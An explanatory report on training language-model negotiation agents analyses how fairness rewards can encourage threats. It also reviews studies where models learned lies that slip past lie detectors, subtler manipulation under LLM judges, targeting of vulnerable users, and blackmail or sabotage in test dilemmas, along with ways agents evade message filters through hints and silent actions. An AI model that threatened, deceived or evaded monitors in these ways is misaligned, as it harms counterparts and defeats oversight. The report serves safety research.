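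Rewarding the Nash product or the worse-off party's payoff discourages A from squeezing B, but it can encourage A to threaten a greedy partner. If B insists on 8 of the 10, the Nash product is 16. A threat that brings B back to an even split raises it to 25. People may be more comfortable with a threat when it produces a fair split, but A is still threatening to harm someone who owed it nothing.

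### A baseline that threats can't move

The Nash product discourages A's threat only because gains in the table are measured from (0, 0). After A announces its threat, failed talks would leave the parties at (−1, −6), and measuring from there reverses the ranking. The coerced split then scores 8.5 × 8.5 = 72.25 and the even split scores 6 × 11 = 66. The worse-off party's gain also reverses. Measured from (0, 0), it is 5 under the even split and 2.5 under the coerced split, but measured from (−1, −6), it is 6 and 8.5. If the baseline moves with threats, a reward meant to promote fairness could therefore reward extortion.

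A developer could make this mistake without noticing. Suppose a program uses a language model to estimate, from each transcript, what the parties would get if the talks failed. After reading the threat, the model would reasonably estimate −1 and −6. To avoid this, the program should store the subtraction baseline, meaning the payoffs without the agent, before the first message.

Even a baseline recorded at the start of the talks can come too late. If B has an offer of 4 from someone else, the Nash solution gives B 7 and A 3. But if A scares off the other bidder before the talks, B starts with nothing to fall back on, and an even split has the highest score. Measured from B's original position, the even split scores only 5 × 1 = 5, compared with 3 × 3 = 9 for the split of 3 and 7. An agent that can act before the talks therefore needs a baseline that predates its actions. The agent should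 still benefit from finding a better offer for its own user, so the rule could allow A to improve its own fallback but never to lower B's.

A reward can include a fair deal and still give the agent a reason to threaten. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* describes a reward that compares the agent's result with a reference deal. When the parties divide items, the reference is the best deal for the agent among those that waste nothing and leave neither side preferring the other's share. Threats can't change this reference, because it depends only on how each side values the items. But the reward still rises with the agent's own payoff, and it rises fastest near the reference.

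Applied to the split of 10, that reward gives 0.50 for an even split and about 0.83 for getting 7.5, while a plain share of the 10 would rise only from 0.50 to 0.75. The curve makes scores comparable between easy and hard scenarios, as the researchers intended, but it would also reward a successful threat slightly more than a plain payoff reward would.

### Selfish and generous negotiators

Experiments on these rewards mostly measure hard bargaining, because few of the games give agents a way to harm each other. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had pairs of small neural networks divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. The networks could make binding proposals, exchange strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start, do both or do neither. Some received their own points as a reward, and others the two players' total.

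The researchers compared each pair's total with the maximum it could have earned by giving each item to the player who valued it more. Pairs rewarded for the total reached 99 per cent of the maximum when they could communicate only through the symbols. One player learned to signal what it valued, and the other used those signals to work out the best division. Selfish pairs with the same channel reached 75 per cent. They sent almost the same symbol every time and took turns grabbing everything.

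Even without communicating, though, the generous pairs reached 95 per cent, while the selfish pairs reached 77. Most of the difference therefore came from the networks' objectives rather than their messages. The selfish networks also couldn't have learned to threaten in words, because they never learned any words. A language model already knows words before it is trained to negotiate, so these results are weak evidence about whether it would use them to threaten.

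Chawla and colleagues tested the inequality formula on people, using the game "Deal or No Deal", in which players divide books, hats and balls. They trained six agents, one for each combination of two rewards and three practice partners. The selfish reward counted only the agent's own points, and the fair reward subtracted 0.75 for every point of difference between the players. The practice partner was a model that imitated people, an agent already trained on the selfish reward, or one already trained on the fair reward. Each agent then negotiated with about 100 people.

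| Agent's reward | Practice partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Total | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5% |
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 20% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 10% |

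On average, people earned more points with the fair agents than with the selfish ones (5.73 against 5.16), and the joint total was higher (11.67 against 10.72). The agents' own scores didn't differ significantly. Selfish agents got better terms when they reached a deal (6.79 against 6.28), but they lost this advantage through failed talks.

The selfish agent trained against another selfish agent is the exception. Its partner wouldn't give in, and a conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure and earned no points, so the agent learned to make concessions. In one conversation it settled for 7 points and left the human with 10. Chawla and colleagues present it as the best of the six. However, its average total is only 0.18 points above that of the fair agent trained with a fair partner, and each average has a standard error of more than 0.4, so the data don't show which of the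 two is better.

The fair reward can give a higher score to a deal that is worse for both players. The same 7–10 deal would score 7 − 0.75 × 3 = 4.75, while a deal worth 5 to each player would score 5. The Nash product would score the 7–10 deal higher, at 70 against 25.

So changing the practice partner did about as much as changing the reward. This is consistent with the split of 10, where A gains by threatening only if the partner usually yields. But Chawla and colleagues couldn't get training to work with a mixture of partners, because learning became unstable when the partner changed during training.

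### Agents that punish unfairness

The experiments in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) did give agents a way to harm each other. Five agents played a simple video game in which they earned a point for each apple they collected. Any agent could fine another, in which case it lost 1 point and the target lost 50. This resembles A's action in the split of 10, but the target's loss is much larger relative to the loss of the agent that harms it.

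The researchers made agents averse either to being ahead, which they compare to guilt, or to being behind, which they compare to envy. In the Harvest game, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. A single envious agent out of five was enough to prevent this, because it fined agents that took too much, but the group lost a huge amount to the fines. In the Cleanup game, apples grow only if somebody removes waste from the water supply, which earns nothing directly. Envy didn't help. When all five agents felt guilt, two of them regularly cleaned and the group earned far more.

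With envy in their reward, agents therefore learned to harm others who were doing better, although no one trained them to threaten. They couldn't write messages, so the experiment can't show whether they would have announced their fines in advance. But the reward removes the main reason to doubt such an announcement, because an agent whose reward falls when it is behind can gain by carrying out a threat.

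In the split of 10, suppose that B leaves the talks for an outside offer worth 6 and A ends up with nothing. If A is selfish, it has no reason to take its harmful action, which would only lower its payoff from 0 to −1. With α at 0.75, A scores B's departure as 0 − 0.75 × 6 = −4.5. If A then takes the harmful action, A gets −1 and B gets 0, which A scores as −1 − 0.75 × 1 = −1.75. Revenge is now the better choice for A, so B has good reason to believe a threat of it.

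A developer who wanted an agent to avoid unfair gains could keep β, the penalty for being ahead, and set α to zero. The agent would then have no reason to punish anyone, but also no reason to turn down a greedy offer.

### Fair agents as easy targets

One objection to a generous reward is that selfish partners will take advantage of it. The next table shows the smallest share of 10 that B would accept rather than have no deal, and the probability B must assign to A carrying out its threat for B to give in and take 2.5. These figures are based on B getting an even split if A backs down and a Nash product of zero if A carries out the threat.

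| B's objective | Smallest share B would accept | B gives in if the chance that A acts is above |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Anything above 0 | 23% |
| Joint welfare | Anything, even 0 | 0% |
| Aversion to inequality (0.75) | Anything above 3 | 42% |
| Worse-off party's payoff | Anything above 0 | 23% |
| Nash product | Anything above 0 | 25% |

An agent that maximises joint welfare is highly vulnerable to threats. Its reward is the same whoever gets the 10, so any risk of losing the total is a reason to give in. If many agents had this reward, threats would nearly always work for selfish agents trained alongside them. Rewarding joint welfare on one side of the market could therefore strengthen the incentive to threaten on the other.

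Cao and colleagues found something similar without threats. They trained a selfish agent in a community of ten that included some generous agents, then tested it against the generous ones. In one version, the selfish agent went first, made binding proposals and faced five generous agents. It got 82 per cent of the value available to it when it couldn't tell the agents apart, and essentially all of it when they had name tags. Hughes and colleagues also admit that their guilty agents were "quite exploitable", since cooperation held up only when the whole group was made up of such agents.

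Conditional cooperation is the standard reply. An agent can be generous to partners that are generous in return and stop when they aren't. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* describes how Advantage Alignment, the training method that produced cooperative but resistant agents, achieves this. It scores each of A's moves roughly as follows:

A's advantage + w × (A's recent advantages) × (B's advantage)

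An advantage is how much better things turned out than in comparable games, and w is a weight. The second term rewards moves that help B when A has been doing well in recent rounds, but it changes sign and rewards moves that hurt B when A has been doing badly. B therefore does better by treating A well.

The researchers tested this partly in Trust-and-Split, a game in which two language models divide coins over several rounds. In each round, the coins have a random value for each player, and the players exchange messages before each claims a number of coins. Suppose 10 coins are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other, and the values swap in the next round. If both players always claim everything, the game splits the coins evenly and each player earns 50 + 5 = 55 over the two rounds. If they let whoever values the coins more take them all, each earns 100.

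Payoff training produced greedy models that could exploit OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which was too cooperative when set to reason only briefly. Models trained with Advantage Alignment kept the higher payoffs with cooperative partners and were harder to exploit than GPT-OSS-120B.

Whether conditional cooperation involves threats depends on how the agent punishes. In Trust-and-Split, an agent can punish a greedy partner only by claiming more coins, which reduces the partner's gain but never causes a loss. Saying "if you grab the coins, so will I" isn't a threat by the subtraction baseline, because without the agent the partner would have no game to earn coins from. Threatening a fine of 50 points would count as a threat. Developers could therefore let an agent withdraw its generosity without letting it do damage. However, conditional cooperation needs more than one round, and many negotiations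 are one-off.

### Disagreement about what is fair

Conditional cooperation also depends on both sides recognising generosity. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows how well-meaning agents can fail to cooperate because their developers chose different definitions of fairness.

Their simplest game has two players who must pick the same concert. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. Maximising joint welfare means choosing Bach, for a total of 5 rather than 4. Maximising the worse-off player's payoff means choosing Stravinsky, for 2 rather than 1. The Nash product, which multiplies the two payoffs, is 4 for either concert, but tossing a coin to choose the concert gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5. Each definition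 of fairness therefore leads to a different choice, and two agents that follow different definitions may end up with nothing.

The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them up. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse when they shared a definition of fairness and much worse when they didn't. In a coin-collecting game, some agents mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

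An agent trained to enforce fairness, and sure that its own standard is right, could sincerely warn a partner that it will punish "unfair" demands. A partner with a different reasonable standard would see this as extortion.

Stastny and colleagues addressed this by giving agents several acceptable definitions and letting them switch when they noticed that a partner was following another one. Pairs then failed only if their lists had nothing in common. But a partner can exploit this flexibility. An agent willing to accept either of two definitions will end up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on, so an agent benefits from accepting only definitions that favor it.

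### Payoffs that nobody can see or compare

All four rewards also need numbers for the other side's payoff, and one person's numbers may not be comparable with another's. Suppose B reports its payoffs on a scale that doubles every figure. Maximising joint welfare would now give B all of the 10, and equalising the gains would give A 6.67 and B 3.33. Maximising the Nash product would still split the 10 evenly, because doubling B's figures doubles the product for every deal and leaves the ranking of deals unchanged. Stastny and colleagues list this as an advantage of the Nash approach over the other two.

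Agents can still exploit the Nash product by lying about their outside options. An agent trained to be fair would need a way to check its partner's claims, or it would give more to liars.

These problems are smaller during training than afterwards because researchers choose both sides' payoffs in a simulated negotiation. Tabacof and Joglekar already calculate joint welfare for every contract, and Zhang and colleagues know the limits of their simulated counterparts. A trained agent doesn't need to see its partner's payoffs, as *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* points out for Advantage Alignment. It relies on what it has learned about how people behave.

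Training on real conversations would be much harder, because the other side may keep its payoffs private or misstate them. Developers could instead reward something they can observe. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains language models on a score for collective alignment and gives zero to any dialogue that ends without agreement. Over 1,900 training steps, the share of dialogues ending in agreement rose from about 92 to 97 per cent. But a successful threat also produces agreement, so a higher rate can't show whether anyone felt forced.

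### What the agent owes its user

People who send an agent to negotiate usually expect it to take their side. An agent rewarded for joint welfare has no reason to stop the desk buyer from paying 59 instead of 41. It might reveal the buyer's limit if that helped close the deal. The user could reasonably call this a betrayal.

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* argues that ordinary assistants are already poor representatives when someone on the other side wants something different, because they learn to be agreeable and open. In one simulated market, the untrained model, a small version of Qwen3, secured 17 per cent of the available surplus for the buyer it represented. After training on the buyer's own result, it secured 84 per cent. The share of its price negotiations that opened below the buyer's target rose from 3 to 78 per cent. A reward for joint welfare would not have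 corrected the untrained model's weakness as a representative.

The objection is weaker when the other side is a person who can walk away. In Chawla and colleagues' experiment, the agents that cared about fairness earned about as much for their own side as the selfish ones did, and people liked them better. The fair agents were at a greater disadvantage against other software, because selfish agents that had rarely experienced failed talks tended to exploit them. The cooperative agents in Anthropic's book exchange sometimes took books their users wanted less, and they also came out slightly behind.

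Developers don't have to choose between total loyalty and total impartiality. They could count the partner's payoff at a fraction λ of the agent's own, so that the reward is u_A + λ × u_B. With λ at 0.5, a buyer's agent would still prefer every lower price to every higher one. But threats would become riskier. In the split of 10, if A acts whenever B refuses, threatening pays only when the failure rate is below

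0.294 × (1 − λ) / (1 + λ)

A purely selfish agent gains from threatening if fewer than 29 per cent of its threats fail. That limit falls to about 10 per cent when λ is 0.5 and to zero when λ is 1. At 0.5, the agent would still favour its user, but it would also still threaten a partner that nearly always gives in.

Fairness can also be a limit on a loyal agent rather than its goal. The agent would maximise its user's payoff, provided the partner gains at least a minimum over a baseline the agent can't change. If the minimum in the split of 10 is 4, A can get at most 6. A threat then adds at most 1 to A's payoff, down from 2.5, and is worth making only if it fails less than one time in seven.

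The same condition would forbid A to carry out its threat, because that would leave B at −6. But A could still make an empty threat, collecting 6 if B believed it and settling for 5 if B didn't. Because the condition covers only the final payoffs, it applies equally to a split of 6 and 4 whether A reached it by frightening B or by making a better case.

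## Can honesty training or a penalty offset a profit reward?

A developer who wants a loyal negotiator can keep the payoff reward and subtract something when the agent misbehaves. Miceli-Barone and colleagues, whose bargainers became less honest even though their training anchored them to the original model, call for a safeguard of this kind before anyone deploys such agents. In the simplest version, a judge, usually a second language model, reads each finished negotiation, and the reward becomes

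R = u_A − P × F

Here u_A is the agent's payoff, F is 1 if the judge flags a lie or a threat and 0 otherwise, and P is the size of the penalty.

### How large the penalty must be

In the split of 10, a threat that always works raises A's payoff from 5 to 7.5. If the judge catches a share D of threats and A loses P for each one caught, the penalty lowers A's payoff by an average of P × D per threat. Threatening then leaves A worse off once P × D exceeds 2.5. The penalty must be above 2.5 if the judge catches every threat, above 5 if it catches half, and above 25 if it catches one in ten.

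False alarms raise these figures. If the judge also flags a share f of ordinary offers, the condition becomes P × (D − f) > 2.5. If the judge catches half of threats and mistakenly flags one ordinary offer in ten, the penalty has to exceed 6.25. The agent would also learn to avoid innocent phrases that the judge flags, such as "I'll buy the one in the shop".

A fixed penalty also fails when the stakes grow. If A and B divide 1,000 instead of 10, and the harms grow in proportion, A gains 250 by threatening. Developers can avoid this by scoring the agent on its share of the surplus, as Liu and colleagues did, because the gain is then 0.25 at any scale.

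*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar trade-off between penalty and detection to a simulated marketplace, where language models write product listings and often invent features. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 per cent of listings contained invented features even when the models were told to be honest. The platform can't check the claims and sees only complaints. Because buyers examine trusted sellers less closely, each complaint lowers a top-rated seller's reputation about 4.6 times as much as it lowers that of a seller with no reputation. The platform also ignores complaints below the rate that an honest seller would attract by mistake. Sellers lied much less once lying reduced their sales, but they also received a note after each fall in their rating, prompting them to reconsider what had caused it. The platform penalises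 working agents and does not retrain them.

### Teaching a seller to mislead less

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, from October 2025, put a measure of deception into the training itself. A seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. The house has a garage and a basement, but it is small, has no backyard and stands in a noisy neighbourhood. A language model estimates what the buyer believes about these five facts before and after the conversation, and the deception score is

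(wrong beliefs after − wrong beliefs before) / number of seller's messages

If a buyer starts with one wrong belief and has three after four messages, the score is 0.5 before rescaling to a range of 0 to 1. The measure's correlation with the ratings of 20 human annotators was 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four alternatives.

The researchers retrained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, in several ways.

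| Version of the model | Task score | Deception score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitates sample dialogues | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitates a filtered set of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Rewarded for the task only (KTO) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Rewarded for low deception only (KTO) | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Rewarded for both (KTO) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
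| Rewarded for low deception only (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The headline result is that the model trained with PPO showed 77.6 per cent less deception than the instruction-tuned version. Its task score also fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, although the researchers say the reduction in deception came without a significant sacrifice in performance. They held out about 2,400 dialogues for testing, so a drop that large is unlikely to be chance.

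The PPO model also had no profit reward to offset, since it was trained only to mislead less. The KTO model rewarded for both goals is closer to the formula above. It misled buyers a third less than the KTO model rewarded only for the task, and did the task equally well. But training on the task reward alone had made the model worse at selling than the original and hardly more deceptive, so there was little added deception for the penalty to offset.

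The study measured deception in the bargaining game "Deal or No Deal" but did not train any models on it. The eight models that played had average deception scores between 0.11 and 0.48. Telling models to maximise their payoff "at all costs" made them less deceptive in this game, which the researchers attributed to its clear goal. The study did not test whether a deception penalty would still work in a negotiation where lying increases the payoff.

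### Lies that get past the detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) gave a model a reward of 2 for a lie that escaped a lie detector, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a lie that the detector caught. The detector used the model's internal activity instead of its words. In one scenario, a company's finance chief asks an app whether anything unusual has happened, and the app's log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children.

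If the detector catches a share D of lies, the average lie is worth 2 − 3D and the truth is worth 1, so honesty should be the better choice once D exceeds one third. But models trained with GRPO, one of the methods Miceli-Barone and colleagues used, lied in the great majority of answers whenever the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies. At 60 per cent, the average lie is worth only 0.2.

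The calculation fails because D describes an average lie, and the model can tell lies that are harder to catch than average. GRPO compares several answers to the same question, so the model learns which kinds of lie get past the detector. After training against a detector that caught 57 per cent of lies, one model lied in 93 per cent of its answers, and almost all of them scored below the detector's alarm level. With a detector that caught 95 per cent, 8 per cent of answers were lies.

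Two other training choices kept models more honest. DPO, which trains on fixed pairs of answers and gives the model little chance to experiment, produced lies in under a quarter of cases at realistic detection rates. A strong KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour, also helped, and it pushed the lying rate towards zero when the detector caught about 70 per cent of lies. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' anchor to the original model did not prevent deception, though they were training bargainers and had no lie detector. Both methods restrict exploration, so a developer who needs the agent to discover better bargaining moves will be reluctant to use either at full strength.

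For the split of 10, P × D must therefore be at least 2.5, where D is the detection rate for the effective threat that the judge detects least often.

### Where the pressure goes

Suppose the judge catches 90 per cent of threats worded with "unless" and 10 per cent of hints, such as "I write a lot of reviews, you know. Shall we say 42?" With a penalty of 5, an explicit threat that always works gains A 2.5 but brings an average penalty of 4.5. A hint that works four times in five, and otherwise leads to an even split, gains A 2 on average and brings an average penalty of 0.5. Training would replace the explicit threats with hints, so the judge would report fewer threats even though A was still making them.

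*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports a similar result for models trained to please users. Using language models as judges to filter out bad outputs during training helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

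That 2024 study dealt with chat assistants, but a bargaining agent has the same reason to threaten only partners who give in.

An agent can also apply pressure through actions instead of messages. Suppose A takes its harmful action once, without comment, and then politely proposes 7.5 for itself. If B gives in for fear that A will do it again, A ends with 6.5, which is still more than 5, and B ends with −3.5. Players in the trucking game could do this by shutting a gate without a word. A judge that reads only messages would find nothing to flag, so the penalty has to cover the agent's actions too.

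Miceli-Barone and colleagues' bargainers kept their bland wording while their prices became greedier, and a penalty on wording would push an agent further toward making greedy offers in bland language. But if A stops threatening and just holds out for 7.5, B gets 0 instead of −6 if it walks away. By the strict definition, that is an improvement, even if B gets the same price.

Deception judges miss some kinds of deception. According to *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, counting deceptive statements misses omissions, rating each statement can let hedged language through, and counting falsehoods misses misleading framing. The paper's own belief measure also misses some omissions. If a buyer already thinks the neighbourhood is quiet, the seller's silence about the noise doesn't make the buyer more wrong, so it adds nothing to the score.

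An honesty penalty can even make threats more dangerous. If the judge subtracts P whenever A backs down from a threat, the penalty works like the forfeit in Schelling's house sale. B then has a reason to believe the threat if P is above 6.

### Training against threats in particular

A search of the preprint server arXiv found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that penalises an agent for threatening. The search covered penalties on threats, coercion, blackmail and extortion in the training of agents and negotiators, as well as work on debt-collection agents. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* instead changes how the target of a threat responds. The gap is unsurprising, since Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, knew of no earlier study devoted to coercion between AI agents. In their scheduling task, where two agents negotiate a meeting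 time for their users, talks that ended without a deal largely cancelled the gains from coercion, while deception raised the agent's score by almost 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A penalty in that task would therefore have had to offset a much larger gain from lying than from threatening.

The closest research on threats is about blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training on examples of an assistant declining similar temptations lowered this to 15 per cent, and examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own dilemmas, worked as well as the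 best examples that closely resembled the test, and the improvement carried over better to other situations. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was not designed to reward blackmail.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on rules that included being honest and avoiding harm, then rewarded it for breaking them by answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps of this reward training, the model trained on the rules gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of the requests, compared with 82 per cent for a model without the rules. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal. Rewarding rule-following on the other prompts at the same time kept the rate to 65 per cent.

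The rules also changed the model's reasoning. The model with the rules preceded 92 per cent of its harmful answers with an argument that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The model without them did so for 34 per cent. A negotiator with a rule against threats might likewise come to treat a threat of bad reviews as firm bargaining. The model's general honesty held up better, and its lying on a separate test barely rose. But its training reward never favoured lying, as a profit reward in haggling can.

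### Reward, data, filter or tools

| Where the developer intervenes | What it can achieve | How pressure gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Makes flagged tactics unprofitable | The agent learns tactics that the judge misses |
| Training data | Makes threats rarer from the start, often at little cost to the task | Later profit training can wear the habit away |
| Filter on messages | Blocks some threats in use, without retraining | Hints, silent actions and repeated drafts |
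| Removing harmful actions | Makes it impossible to carry out a threat | The agent can still bluff |

A filter quickly becomes less effective if the agent can redraft. If it catches 80 per cent of threats, at least one of three independent threatening drafts will get through 49 per cent of the time. CICERO's plan check had the same kind of weakness. If the agent also trains with the filter switched on, it gets the feedback it needs to write threats the filter misses.

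Removing options is the most dependable of the four approaches, and debt collection offers a working example. Thai law forbids collectors to threaten debtors. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, built a telephone agent that speaks only sentences from an approved catalogue, 57 in a typical deployment, and uses only the tools that the creditor's procedure allows at that point. No sentence in the catalogue may be a threat, so the agent can't make one in words, whatever its training rewards. It could still pressure debtors through repetition, but creditors can cap how often it asks for payment, and United States law presumes harassment when a collector places more than seven calls in seven days.

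In the same project, one document generated both the agent's training and its tests. When the researchers audited it, they found 11 defects, three of which the tests couldn't detect. A reward judge could likewise miss the same hinted threats twice if a developer used it both to penalise threats in training and to count them afterwards. Cundy and Gleave recommend a separate monitor that played no part in training.

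A catalogue of 57 sentences is too narrow for most bargaining, but a developer can let an agent write freely and still withhold the tools for doing harm. Any threat that the agent itself will do harm is then a bluff, and a program could catch it by checking it against the list of tools. The agent can no longer make sincere threats of this kind, which would pass an honesty test. This works less well if the agent has a web browser, because it can use the same browser to look up prices and post reviews. It also works less well if the agent writes "my client will post the reviews", because the client can carry out that threat.
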